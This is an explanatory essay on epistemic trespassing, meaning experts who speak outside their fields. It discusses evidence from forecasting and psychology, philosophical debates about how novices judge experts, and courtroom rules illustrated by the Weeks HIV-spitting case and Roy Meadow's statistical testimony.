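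Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other specialities, but they were not very accurate themselves, and simple statistical rules often beat them. In the earlier formula, t hardly matters when an expert is little better than a novice in her own field, because she has almost no advantage to lose by leaving it. A specialist on Latin America who predicts elections in Eastern Europe may do no worse than specialists on that region and still not be worth listening to.

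The result may not apply to other subjects. A toxicologist can learn from repeated tests whether her methods work, whereas a political forecaster gets slow and ambiguous feedback on events that never recur in the same form. Where specialists are reliably right, as they are about many drug doses, an outsider who disagrees with them is more likely to be wrong. Tetlock's findings are a reason to check how good a field's own experts are before criticizing someone for trespassing on it, as Smith also asks critics to do.

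### Why good method is not enough

These studies suggest that experts' skill at conducting an inquiry carries over to a new field better than their knowledge of a subject. The outsiders knew how to compare sources, test a theory and control an experiment, but they were less likely to know which experiments would work in practice, which test mattered or what a phrase meant to its first readers. Skill at inquiry also seems to carry over less well to more distant fields, since the political scientists from other specialities kept some of it when working on the Soviet problem and the chemists apparently kept none.

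An expert who lacks only the background knowledge can still go badly wrong, because most questions require both. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an expert's methods have a 90% chance of working in the new field, that she has a 30% chance of having the knowledge needed to apply them, and that these chances are independent. The chance that she has everything she needs is then:

t = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

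With the earlier figures of 90% for an expert in her own field and 55% for a novice, she can expect to be right about 64% of the time, only about 9 percentage points more than a novice despite her excellent methods. If she could raise her chance of having the knowledge to 90%, t would rise to 0.81 and her expected accuracy to about 83%. This is a good reason for an expert to seek an easement by working with someone in the other field.

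Pauling's mistake fits this pattern. He knew that a fair comparison needs similar groups of patients. But to see that Cameron's groups were not similar, he also had to know how much doctors can differ in which patients they call "untreatable".

### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its critics

Outsiders could compensate for their missing knowledge if they knew it was missing. Ballantyne predicts that many won't notice the gap. He bases this mainly on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to be unaware of how little they know.

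Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) tested Cornell University undergraduates on logic, grammar and their judgment of what was funny, and asked them to estimate how they compared with other students. The lowest-scoring quarter were, on average, at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning explained that people often need the same knowledge to recognise a correct answer as to produce one. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't see the mistake when rereading the sentence. In a further experiment, students who received some logic training became better at judging how they had done on the test.

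Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if poor performers had no special blindness. The lowest quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile. If nobody had any idea how well they had done and everyone guessed the 62nd percentile, the lowest quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points, and the highest quarter, who average about the 88th percentile, would underestimate themselves by about 26. A graph of these guesses would seem to show that poor performers were unusually bad at judging themselves, although everyone was equally ignorant. The students' real guesses did rise with their scores, but not by much.

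Luck adds to the effect. Some of the students with the lowest scores are better than their scores suggest, because they were tired or got the questions they found hardest. If they judge their own ability correctly, they will seem to overrate themselves. Some of the highest scorers were lucky and will seem to underrate themselves for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that it could explain the original findings when combined with most people's tendency to think they are above average.

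The dispute has since narrowed but not ended. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared more than 900 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores, using statistical methods less open to these objections. They found no good evidence of the effect and concluded in their title that it is "(mostly) a statistical artefact". Rachel Jansen and colleagues (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with thousands of participants and compared several mathematical models of how people judge themselves. In the model that fitted best, people with low scores were worse at telling whether their answers were right. So the famous graph exaggerates the effect, but part of it may be real.

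Ballantyne's argument doesn't require everything the famous Dunning-Kruger graph seems to show. If people in general judge their own performance poorly and tend to be optimistic, a trespasser will often be overconfident whether or not ignorance makes the problem worse. But Ballantyne calls the Dunning-Kruger effect "well-confirmed", which is too strong given the dispute, and he applies it to experts working outside their fields, whom Kruger and Dunning didn't test. A student who is bad at grammar may never have been good at anything like it, but a chemist with two Nobel Prizes knows what it is to understand a subject thoroughly and might be expected to notice when he doesn't.

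### Feeling knowledgeable

The experience of really understanding something may also mislead people. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about a subject such as personal finance, and then how well they knew a list of terms. Some of the terms, such as "annualized credit", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the made-up terms. The same happened in other subjects, and even when the researchers warned participants that some terms didn't exist.

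In another experiment, Atir and colleagues changed how knowledgeable people felt. Participants who took an easy geography quiz felt more knowledgeable about geography than those who took a hard one, and were more likely to claim to know of places that don't exist. The quiz had taught them nothing that would explain the difference. People seem to have inferred from their general sense of being good at the subject that they must know a particular thing.

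These participants were members of the public judging a subject they felt they knew, so the study doesn't show that a physicist will claim to know invented terms in theology. But it suggests how an expert could go wrong at the edge of a field. Pauling had good reason to feel knowledgeable about vitamin C, and a question about vitamin C and cancer could easily have seemed to fall within what he knew. The University of Michigan's *Epistemic Trespassing in Public Discourse*, a plan for Dunning and Ballantyne's joint research, lists people's sense of being experts among the hypothesized predictors of trespassing.

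In *The Curse of Expertise*, Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil (2016) tested whether people know how well they can explain things. Participants rated their understanding of a topic, wrote a full explanation and then rated themselves again. People with more education judged themselves accurately on familiar everyday topics, but they were too confident about topics from the subject they had studied at university, and those ratings fell after they tried to explain them. Fisher and Keil attribute this overconfidence to graduates not realising how much detail they have forgotten.

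Fisher and Keil's "experts" were people with a degree in a subject, so many were not experts in Ballantyne's sense, and they were overconfident within that subject. This doesn't fit well with a simple account of trespassing, on which people judge themselves accurately in their own field and badly outside it. It fits hybridized questions better, because the part of the question that belongs to an expert's own field may be what makes her too confident about the whole. Their procedure also suggests an easy test. Before giving an opinion on television, an expert could try to write out the full explanation and see where she gets stuck.

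Knowing how science works might make people more careful about other fields. Ballantyne and Dunning report a survey from Dunning's laboratory about vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. The people who dismissed scientists' conclusions were overwhelmingly those who knew little about the scientific method, often because they believed that scientists could say whatever they liked. People who understood how the method limits scientists' claims trusted scientists more. If the same were true of experts, scientists would be unusually willing to defer to one another. But the survey tested non-experts, and it can't show that knowledge of the method caused their trust. Pauling understood the method well enough to ask for a randomized trial, but he still accused the people who ran it of fraud.

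### Experts who knew they were lost

The few observations of experts working with unfamiliar material are more encouraging. Wineburg counted how often his two historians admitted confusion, asked a question or mentioned a gap in their knowledge. The outsider did so 21 times and the Lincoln specialist seven. The outsider began at the third sentence of the first document, remarking that he wasn't sure what he did and didn't know about Lincoln. He then used his questions to decide what to look for in the other documents. He knew less than the specialist but was much more aware of the gaps in his knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of what the Dunning-Kruger effect would lead one to expect.

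Wineburg also describes an expert in number theory to whom Alan Schoenfeld (1985) gave a geometry problem. The mathematician hadn't studied geometry for years and began by admitting that he didn't know where to start, but he worked his way to a solution. A group of college students who knew more about the topic failed to solve the problem.

Circumstances helped both men notice their limits. The historian was thinking aloud for a psychologist, and every page contained names and phrases he couldn't place. The mathematician was facing a problem he couldn't immediately solve. Neither had a theory of his own to defend or an audience that expected a confident answer. A historian who had already published a book on Lincoln's racism might have admitted far less.

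The other studies of experts give little evidence about whether experts notice when their skill doesn't carry over. Schunn and Anderson's outsiders kept their experiments simpler than the memory researchers did, which could be a sign of caution but could also be the ordinary way to start on a new problem. Tetlock's forecasters stated their confidence as probabilities, and as a group they were too confident. But they were too confident in their own speciality as well, so their overconfidence outside it doesn't show that they failed to notice they had left it.

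A direct test would ask experts to rate their confidence on questions inside their field, plainly outside it, and only seemingly within it. The case of Wineburg's historian suggests that experts may judge their own knowledge well on questions plainly outside their field, while the results with invented financial terms suggest that they may judge it badly on questions that only look familiar. If so, DiPaolo can fairly accuse a chemist of neglect for making confident claims about Soviet farming, because a careful chemist would have noticed how little he knew. It is harder to accuse a chemist who makes claims about what a vitamin does to a tumour, though listeners are more likely to believe him.

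## Whether a novice can tell when an expert has left their field

A listener can probably tell that a chemist is speaking outside his expertise when he explains how to run Soviet farms. It is harder to tell when he talks about vitamin C and cancer, because the listener has to know that judging a treatment takes more than chemistry.

The usual signs of expertise don't help novices much, because a trespasser's doctorate and prizes are genuine. Watson points out that novices need to recognise both whether someone is an expert and when that expert is speaking within their own field. Most philosophers who write about novices have studied the broader problem of how to choose between experts who disagree.

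### What Goldman's criteria reveal about range

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that novices could compare experts by how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, how people qualified to assess experts rate them (credentials are one sign of this), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right. Neil Levy examines these criteria in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. The criteria are less useful for judging how far an expert's competence extends than for comparing experts.

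A novice can't tell whether experts have left their field by looking at their interests and biases. A toxicologist paid by a chemical company is still an expert in toxicology, and a trespasser may have nothing to gain. Skill in argument is only a slightly better guide. A debate can expose someone who barely knows the subject, but Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outperform real experts who don't debate well. A physicist who has defended his ideas at seminars for 30 years may sound confident on any subject.

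Agreement among experts is useful once the novice knows which experts to count. If nearly all cancer specialists reject a claim about cancer, she has good reason to doubt it, whether or not the person who made it is trespassing. But she must first decide that the question belongs to cancer specialists. A petition signed by thousands of scientists can look like expert agreement even if few of them study the subject.

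Credentials are more direct evidence because they usually name a subject. Levy and Julian Savulescu, in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, hold that degrees, prizes and publications add weight to what experts say only when they speak about their own field. But the subject a credential names is often too broad. A medical degree, for example, doesn't show whether a doctor can judge a clinical trial.

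A track record can be more precise, but only about the kind of success the novice has seen. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new pads work well, the customer has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but hardly any that the mechanic was right to replace the old ones. To check that properly, the customer would need a large sample of drivers sent to different mechanics at random.

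### Levy's argument against the criteria

Goldman wanted to answer the philosopher John Hardwig, who thought that novices can gain knowledge by trusting experts but have no good reasons of their own for doing so. If Hardwig is right, people who trust the right expert are lucky. Goldman hoped his criteria would let a novice explain why her trust is well placed and her neighbour's is not.

Levy accepts that people use criteria like these, and that doing so is appropriate, but he denies that the criteria can give novices the kind of reason Goldman wanted. Agreement among a hundred experts, for instance, is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion only if the hundred formed their views somewhat independently. This is why climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of groupthink. To assess the accusation, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists rely on one another and how much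 they ought to. All scientists rely on colleagues. A biologist who has never specialised in evolutionary theory accepts it partly on trust, and she would be a worse biologist if she didn't. The right amount of reliance varies even within a discipline, so only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell when its members rely on each other too much.

Track records can be just as hard to assess. In the debate over lockdowns, one question was how many deaths an economic slump would cause. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. He also cites evidence that overall death rates tend to fall during recessions. If experts can't agree on what happened after 2008, a novice has little hope of checking who predicted it correctly.

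Levy then compares novices with trespassers. Philosophers regard trespassers' judgments outside their field as unreliable even though trespassers are real experts, and novices have even less basis for judgment. A novice who decides which side of a scientific dispute is right, or which side's experts are more reliable, is also judging a matter in which she lacks competence. She isn't an expert, so by definition she isn't trespassing, but Levy thinks she commits the same fault and that her verdict is at least as unreliable.

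To decide whether an expert has left their field, a novice must judge where the field ends and whether skills learned in it work elsewhere. Levy says that these judgments also take expertise. On his view, a novice who accuses an expert of trespassing is doing something close to trespassing herself.

He thinks novices use the criteria to extend trust they already have. People who trust well-known universities come to trust their professors, and people who trust an institute run by climate sceptics come to trust its fellows. Both groups may check credentials conscientiously, and the sceptics will find some to check, because the organisations that promote doubt have founded their own institutions and awarded their own prizes. The sceptics' mistake usually lies in the sources they trusted to begin with, so applying the criteria more carefully won't help them.

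### From persistent disputes to all disputes

Levy draws most of his examples from lasting disputes, such as those over climate change and lockdowns. He observes that if a criterion could easily settle a dispute, people would usually have used it to do so already. This plausibly explains why the criteria fail in his examples, but it also makes the examples a biased sample. They mostly leave out disputes that the criteria have settled, so they can't show how well the criteria work in general.

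Levy partly allows for this. He accepts that a record of successful repairs can help someone choose between two mechanics, and he usually limits his claim to disputes that persist. But he concludes that philosophers can give novices little useful advice about choosing experts, and he puts no such limit on his claim about detecting trespassers. That unrestricted claim doesn't follow, because even if it takes expertise to decide whether an immunologist can judge a vaccine trial, as it may, most people can see that a bridge engineer's training didn't cover vaccines. Satta, in his work on expert witnesses, thinks that even jurors can often spot trespassing.

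How much this matters depends on how many cases are easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice correctly judges whether an expert is within their field in 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, which is no better than chance. She will be right 86% of the time if 80% of cases are easy (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5), but only 59% of the time if 20% are. Levy doesn't estimate the proportion of easy cases, and nobody seems to have measured it.

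Levy could reply that people don't need advice about easy cases. But they can miss an easy case because they never ask what an expert's field is, and Levy grants that reminders to check credentials are sometimes helpful.

His own account of how trust spreads also suggests that trespassers should be easier to catch than other unreliable sources. Climate sceptics with their own institutes can ignore mainstream ones, but a trespasser usually gets his authority from the mainstream. Readers who believed Seitz because he had been president of the National Academy of Sciences already trusted the Academy, which had disowned his petition. Those who admired Pauling for his Nobel Prize in Chemistry knew which subject it was for. These readers only needed to apply their existing trust more consistently, although this wouldn't have helped anyone who believed Seitz only because they liked his conclusion.

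### A council of trust on Wakefield's paper

Watson is more optimistic because he doesn't expect novices to judge alone. He advises them to consult several experts from fields close to the one in question, a group he calls a "council of trust". His example is someone in 1999 who has just heard about Wakefield's paper on autism and wonders whether vaccines are safe.

A medical researcher, even one who didn't work on vaccines, could have told her that this was only one study and that scientists usually wait for more before fully trusting a result. An immunologist could have added that Wakefield supported separate vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, so even if he was right about the combined one, he had given no reason to doubt vaccines in general. The immunologist could also have said that Wakefield was a gastroenterologist, not an expert on how vaccines work or what effects they have.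 Watson thinks these conversations could have calmed her fears long before *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

All of this would have been good advice, but only the last point concerned Wakefield's field. The point about single studies may have been the most useful, because it would have applied equally to a paper by an immunologist and the listener could have acted on it without deciding who was competent. The council probably wouldn't have discovered that the paper was fraudulent.

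Checking that an expert is speaking within their field can't protect novices from dishonest or reckless specialists. *Misplaced trust in expertise* uses "rogue experts" for people who have the relevant competence but systematically give unreliable advice, and suggests that they may be more dangerous to novices than trespassers are. It names Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on mRNA vaccines, among the scientists who promoted misconceptions about the COVID-19 vaccines. A novice who asked only whether his background matched the subject would probably have been reassured.

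Levy could object that the novice still has to choose the council. If she asks her own doctor to recommend an immunologist, she extends her existing trust in the doctor to the immunologist. Watson borrows a partial answer from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, which starts from something novices can check. People can see that nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs work, so they have reason to trust nuclear engineers. The engineers rely on particle physicists, so people also have some reason to trust particle physicists, even though they can't assess particle physics themselves. This is a good reason to trust the field as a whole, but it doesn't show which questions a particular physicist can answer. A working reactor, for example, is no evidence that a physicist understands what radiation does to the thyroid.

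### Who should sit on a council

Watson sets three conditions. Members should come from different fields, because experts from the same field tend to frame a problem the same way. They should also be free to disagree. As a hospital ethics consultant, Watson sometimes has to ask a second doctor to independently review a patient's treatment, and too often the second doctor says that the first is a good doctor whom they wouldn't contradict. Finally, the members' fields should be closely related to the field in question.

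For the first two conditions, Watson relies on later research by Philip Tetlock, in which teams forecasting political and military events were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Watson reports that the teams did well only if their members were diverse and could voice any concern. This evidence is relevant but indirect, because the teams were predicting events, not deciding whether an expert had strayed into another field.

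Watson's evidence for consulting experts in neighbouring fields is weaker. He takes the many unsolved problems on InnoCentive's website as a warning against listening to experts from distant fields. But those problems may have been harder, and coming from a distant field seemed to help the solvers there. A better reason to consult neighbours is that someone from a distant field may know no more than the novice about where the expert's field ends. A pharmacist can probably tell when a lung specialist's claims about drugs go beyond the specialist's knowledge, but a geologist can't.

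A council can formally meet these conditions and still mislead the person who chose it. Watson describes a reader with partisan views about the historical Jesus, who could easily find a historian, a biblical scholar, a classicist and an expert in ancient languages who all agree with her. Consulting them would only make her more certain. Watson quotes Nguyen's warning that people with a poor sense of whom to trust will "only amplify" their flaws by checking their beliefs this way. The reader could reduce the risk by asking a university department to suggest experts before she knows what they think, provided she trusts the department.

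Councils also fail in fields that Nguyen calls "cognitive islands", where novices can neither judge success directly, as they can with axe throwing, nor assess experts through a neighbouring field, as they can with particle physics. Watson suggests topology, the study of properties that shapes keep when they are stretched or bent, but this is a doubtful example because topology is a standard part of university mathematics and mathematicians in many other specialities use it. Some parts of philosophy may fit better, since they produce no results that a novice could test and scholars in nearby disciplines disagree about who is competent in them. In such a field, a novice can't tell a trespasser from an outsider who has noticed that the people working in it are what Smith calls squatters.

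### Experiments on matching experts to questions

Levy and Watson both make assumptions about what ordinary people can judge, and psychologists have tested some of these. Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm (2016) gave 98 undergraduates at the University of Münster texts on climate change and physics, adapted from papers in *Nature* and *Science*. They asked the students which experts on a list, including a biologist, an economist and a physicist, might have contributed to each text, then compared the answers with each discipline's relevance, as measured by the papers' citations. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in WAMC's *We May Not Need An Electorate Of Scientists* (2016), reports strong correlations between the two for every text, although most of the students said they knew very little about the topics.

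This is evidence against the strongest version of Levy's claim, because the students identified the relevant disciplines without being experts in them. Lombrozo adds that university students probably know more science than most voters, and that each side in a public controversy usually has experts from the relevant disciplines. The test was also easier than spotting most trespassers, because disciplines are much broader than fields in Ballantyne's sense. For example, a student who matched "cancer" with "doctor" would have accepted Cameron as a judge of cancer treatments.

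*Developing expectations regarding the boundaries of expertise* (Landrum and Mills, 2015) reports three experiments in which adults and elementary-school children judged what specialists and generalists were likely to know. Younger children credited generalists with more detailed trivia than older children and adults did. Children and adults realised that someone who understands the principles behind one topic can apply them to a closely related one. But when the topic was slightly less closely related, they didn't expect the expert to know any more than they did themselves.

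So people sometimes underestimated how far an expert's knowledge extended, the opposite of the mistake they make when they believe a trespasser. Watson's neighbours could suffer from this, since a patient might ignore a lung specialist's sound advice about a drug. But the experiments dealt with what experts were likely to know. People may react differently to a famous scientist who confidently tells them something they hope is true.

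Two more recent studies tested whether people discount an expert who is speaking outside their field. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, ran three experiments with 105 psychology students, 110 people recruited online from 22 countries, and 105 Australians. Each participant read 16 short news articles in which a scientist reported a finding and a critic called it debatable. The critic's title, such as "professor", was the same in every version of an article, but their field was either the relevant one or a different one. For example, one critic was an evolutionary ecologist in some versions and a microbiologist in others. The critic also had a vested interest in some articles but not others.

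In all three groups, participants trusted the original scientist more, and believed the finding more, if the critic came from the wrong field. The effect on belief was small. On a scale from 0 to 10, the Australians' average belief in a finding was 6.83 if its critic came from another field and 6.37 if the critic came from the right one. Their ratings of the critics' trustworthiness differed much more, averaging 3.39 for outsiders and 5.52 for relevant experts. People can therefore notice that a critic is speaking outside their field without becoming much more likely to believe the finding being criticized.

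Participants who scored higher on tests of scientific knowledge or reasoning gave more weight to the critic's field when deciding how far to trust the original scientist. The articles gave the critic's speciality in the same sentence as the criticism, and van Antwerpen and colleagues deliberately chose uncontroversial findings. Every article included a critic, so the experiments can't show how much doubt an outsider creates compared with no critic.

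Plantec, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *Social Science Expertise Need Credible Engagement to Reach the Public*, used a format closer to ordinary public debate. They showed each of 1,080 French adults one version of a newspaper opinion piece on a current policy topic, varying the author at random. Readers trusted social scientists more than practitioners such as chief executives, but mainly when the scholars wrote about their own field. An economist writing about sociology had little advantage over a practitioner, though this doesn't mean that readers stopped believing the economist.

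These experiments support Watson more than Levy, but they mostly cover cases that don't threaten Levy's view. Participants saw each expert's speciality stated plainly, and any mismatch with the topic was between recognised disciplines. None of the studies tested a hybridized question. The best psychological evidence that novices can spot a trespasser therefore comes from cases where experts should also find it easiest to notice that they have left their field.

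### Questions a novice can ask

The experiments suggest that novices do best when they can compare a specific question with a specific kind of expertise. A listener can make that comparison for herself by asking:

1. What exactly is the expert claiming, and what kind of evidence would settle it?
2. Has this expert trained or worked with that kind of evidence, on this kind of subject?
3. Who does study this question, and do most of them agree?
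4. If I still can't tell, what does someone from a neighbouring field think, whom I didn't choose for their opinion?

A novice who starts by asking about the expert may stop at "he is a chemist and vitamin C is a chemical". If she first asks how anyone could find out whether the vitamin prolongs life, she is more likely to think of comparing patients, and then to wonder whether a chemist knows how to do that.

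Seitz's statement about passive smoking is an easy case. A reader could guess that researchers would have to compare the health of people who live or work with smokers with that of people who don't, and Seitz's work on the physics of solids had involved nothing like that. Without judging his arguments, she could see that his eminence in physics was no reason to accept them, and she would then look for what epidemiologists had found. Levy would point out that she would still be trusting whoever told her about Seitz's career, but his supporters and critics could agree on what he had worked on.

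Someone who heard a virologist defend a lockdown on television in the spring of 2020 would have struggled to tell whether the virologist had left their field. Judging whether a lockdown would do more good than harm required evidence on everything from how the virus spreads to the effects of unemployment and isolation. Virologists, economists and psychologists had each worked with some of this evidence, but nobody had worked with all of it. Asking the specialists wouldn't have settled the matter. Levy and Savulescu report that epidemiologists' predictions of the death toll differed dramatically, and that the leading review of social distancing and quarantine against respiratory viruses had found small or uncertain effects. Researchers also didn't yet know how many infected people had no symptoms, so they couldn't tell how deadly the virus was.

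A council wouldn't have settled the matter for the viewer, and Watson admits that councils are of little help with new or urgent problems. They could still expose the most extreme claims about the virus, but they couldn't show who had gone too far on lockdowns. Levy and Savulescu wanted outsiders to speak up at that stage because a consensus becomes reliable only after people with many kinds of expertise have tested it. The viewer could trust the virologist more on infection than on whether a lockdown would do more good than harm, though she would still have had to decide whether to visit her elderly parents.

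Levy would rather improve the institutions novices use than give novices more advice. As towns grew and people began trading with strangers, buyers could no longer rely on knowing a seller's reputation, so governments, trade associations and stock exchanges took over some of the checking of sellers. Levy wants similar arrangements for expertise, to make genuine experts easier to find than charlatans. He recognises that governments and companies would be tempted to abuse the power to decide who counts as an expert.

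## How courts keep expert witnesses within their field

Courts try to decide whether a question falls within an expert's field before jurors hear the answer. Jurors are novices on most subjects that expert witnesses discuss, and they can't consult someone from a neighbouring field. Judges therefore do some of the checking that Levy wants institutions to do for the public.

### Qualification and method in American courts

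Ordinary witnesses in an American federal court testify about what they saw or heard for themselves. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness qualified by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education" may also give expert opinions. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case.

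A witness can be qualified without using a reliable method, or the reverse. A virologist who relies on a blood test she invented but never checked is using an unreliable method, but she is qualified and so isn't trespassing. An orthopaedic surgeon who cites a well-designed study of a virus is trespassing, because he may not be qualified to interpret the study even if its method is sound.

Satta points out that American legal scholars have concentrated on method. Under the Frye test, from 1923, courts admitted a scientific technique only if scientists in the relevant field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges a more flexible test, which includes asking whether anyone has tested the technique and whether it has passed peer review. Neither test directly settles who is an expert, but the Court later added that witnesses must work with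 the same "intellectual rigor" as an expert "in the relevant field", which a trespasser will find hard.

A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 spelled out that the party calling an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. This was already the law, but Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had instead admitted doubtful testimony and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it. The amendment also directs judges to check that the opinion reflects a reliable use of the expert's methods, so that a qualified witness can't claim more than those methods support. A separate rule, 104(a), governs whether the witness is qualified, and Furman's committee now proposes to add the same standard of proof to that rule.

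### The duty to speak up in England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales can also refuse to hear an unqualified expert, but the rules there place more responsibility on the experts themselves. The Criminal Procedure Rules require experts to give opinions only within their area of expertise and to define that area in their reports and in the witness box. They must also tell the court about any question whose answer would fall outside that area. Experts in civil cases have a similar duty under the guidance to Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules. In both kinds of case, an expert's duty to the court overrides any obligation to the party paying them.

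Much of this comes from a 1993 shipping case, *The Ikarian Reefer*, in which the judge listed the duties of expert witnesses, including making it clear when a question fell outside their expertise. An expert who does this before answering gives the judge a chance to stop the answer, which a television viewer can't do. But like Gerken's disclaimers, this duty only works if experts notice when a question is outside their field.

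### Satta's case against answering at all

Under Satta's "No Courtroom Trespassing Principle", expert witnesses should make no claim outside their area of expertise if normally only a qualified expert could make it in court. He contrasts this with Gerken's guideline, using one of Gerken's examples. A psychologist who specialises in colour vision is testifying as an expert, and under cross-examination she starts to discuss the significance of the defendant's troubled social environment. Gerken would have her say that this is outside her expertise, but Satta thinks she should not discuss it even with that disclaimer.

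Jurors may forget a disclaimer, but Satta's more important argument is that they can take the judge's silence as a sign of the witness's competence. Courts keep evidence out unless it meets the rules. A juror who knows this can reason that if the psychologist weren't competent to answer, the judge would have stopped her. Letting her continue therefore gives the jury evidence of expertise that conflicts with her disclaimer. If the court followed its own rules, the opposing lawyer would object as soon as she said "I'm not an expert on this, but", and the jury would never hear the rest.

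This argument depends on jurors knowing how courts admit evidence. Jurors who don't know may take the disclaimer at face value, as a television viewer might. But they may also defer to anyone the judge has introduced as an expert, so the disclaimer isn't much safer with them.

Satta adds that testifying as an expert is a privilege, and that witnesses who abuse it make it harder for jurors to reach a just verdict when someone's liberty may be at stake. He leaves a small role for disclaimers, in that a witness who realises she has accidentally strayed outside her field should say so immediately.

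Satta is more optimistic than Levy about whether novices can catch trespassers, at least in court. A juror only has to work out whether a witness is an expert on the subject, not which of two experts is right. Lawyers can question witnesses under oath about their degrees, their published research and whether other specialists rely on it. Satta also borrows a ranking from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. From lowest to highest, it lists laypeople, scientists from other fields, people trained in the field, those who publish in it and its leaders. He expects the worst trespassers to be the easiest to spot, because their own fields are furthest from the question.

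### Four experts on HIV in a Texas courtroom

In 1988, Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, tried to escape during a transfer between prisons. He said he was "going to take somebody with him" and spat twice in a guard's face. The state charged him with attempted murder, so prosecutors had to show that the spitting could have killed the guard. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but the court let four people testify as experts on the virus. Satta takes their qualifications and claims from the appeal court's account.

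| Witness | Called by | Background | Testimony about saliva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Dowell | Prosecution | Infectious-disease doctor at Baylor College of Medicine | Doctors were uncertain, and the possibility was "low but certainly not zero" |
| Paul Cameron | Prosecution | Psychologist with no training in medicine or the life sciences, who said he spent much of his time reading research | Most experts agreed that there had been about ten cases of transmission |
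| Lorraine Day | Prosecution | Orthopaedic surgeon with no formal training in infectious diseases, who had begun researching AIDS on her own | There were documented cases, and the guard could have caught the virus |
| Richard Pollard | Defence | Professor of internal medicine and microbiology who directed research on HIV | Nobody had shown that saliva could transmit HIV, and the virus in saliva was inactive |

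The two witnesses with the least relevant training made the strongest claims for the prosecution. They contradicted its own specialist, Dowell, who had said only that doctors were uncertain. Pollard was the best qualified and offered other explanations for the cases that Cameron and Day described. The jury convicted Weeks anyway and, because he had two earlier felony convictions, sentenced him to life in prison.

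Satta argues that the judge should not have let Cameron and Day testify, since nobody needs special skill to tell orthopaedic surgery from infectious disease. He is surely right about that, but the jurors had the same information about the witnesses and still convicted. They may have missed the trespassing, or noticed it and given it little weight. Satta acknowledges that jurors find it hard to treat someone as unqualified after the judge has admitted them as an expert.

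Excluding Cameron and Day might not have saved Weeks from conviction, because Dowell, a specialist in infectious diseases, had also refused to rule out transmission. Satta wonders whether Dowell was trespassing slightly too, since the court record doesn't show that he had done research on HIV. Texas law required an act that "tends" to cause death. According to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard the case, the Texas appeal court had treated "tends" as meaning "could", so a small possibility might have been enough. Weeks argued in *Weeks v. Scott* that the law required more than a theoretical possibility, but the Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction.

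The appeals did little to correct the original mistake. McCloud's *Weeks v. State* (1992) lists the five points on which Weeks's lawyers first appealed, and none challenged the qualifications of the prosecution's experts. The lawyers did argue that the evidence was insufficient, but on that point an appeal court views the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict, so Cameron's and Day's opinions counted in support of the conviction. Two civil rights groups asked the court to accept as an established fact that spitting can't transmit HIV. It refused, because the jury had "chose[n] to believe" the witnesses who testified otherwise. When the case reached a federal district court, Gilmore's *Memorandum and Order* called the evidence "highly controverted" but sufficient.

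Even if the lawyers had challenged the witnesses' qualifications, they might have lost. In federal cases, appeals courts overturn a trial judge's decision to admit an expert only if it was clearly wrong. Satta advises lawyers to expose trespassers in cross-examination as well as on appeal.

Texas courts accepted similar evidence again in *Campbell v. State*. The Center for HIV Law and Policy (2009) describes how Campbell, an HIV-positive man, received 35 years for spitting at a police officer. A witness named Armas testified that there were "nonpublished cases" of transmission through saliva, although she had never seen a patient infected that way. Jurors had no way to check those cases. Rule 702's requirement of sufficient facts or data is meant to exclude this kind of claim, however well qualified the witness.

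### Roy Meadow and the odds of 1 in 73 million

Credentials would have been much less help to a court with Roy Meadow, an eminent English paediatrician who testified about how babies die. He testified for the prosecution at the 1999 trial of Sally Clark, a solicitor accused of murdering her two baby sons, who had died in 1996 and 1998. One possible explanation was that both had died of sudden infant death syndrome, in which a baby dies and doctors can find no cause. Meadow told the jury that the chance of two such deaths in a family like Clark's was 1 in 73 million. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a horse race, four years running.

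The figure came from a large study of infant deaths in England. For a family in which nobody smoked, someone had paid work and the mother was over 26, the study put the chance of one sudden infant death at 1 in 8,543. Multiplying this by itself gives the chance of two:

1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million

This calculation is valid only if the two deaths are independent, meaning the first makes the second no more likely. Brothers share genes and a home, so whatever contributed to one death may also contribute to the other. If, to use an invented number, the risk for a second baby rose to 1 in 1,000 after the first had died, the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 8.5 million, more than eight times as high as Meadow's figure.

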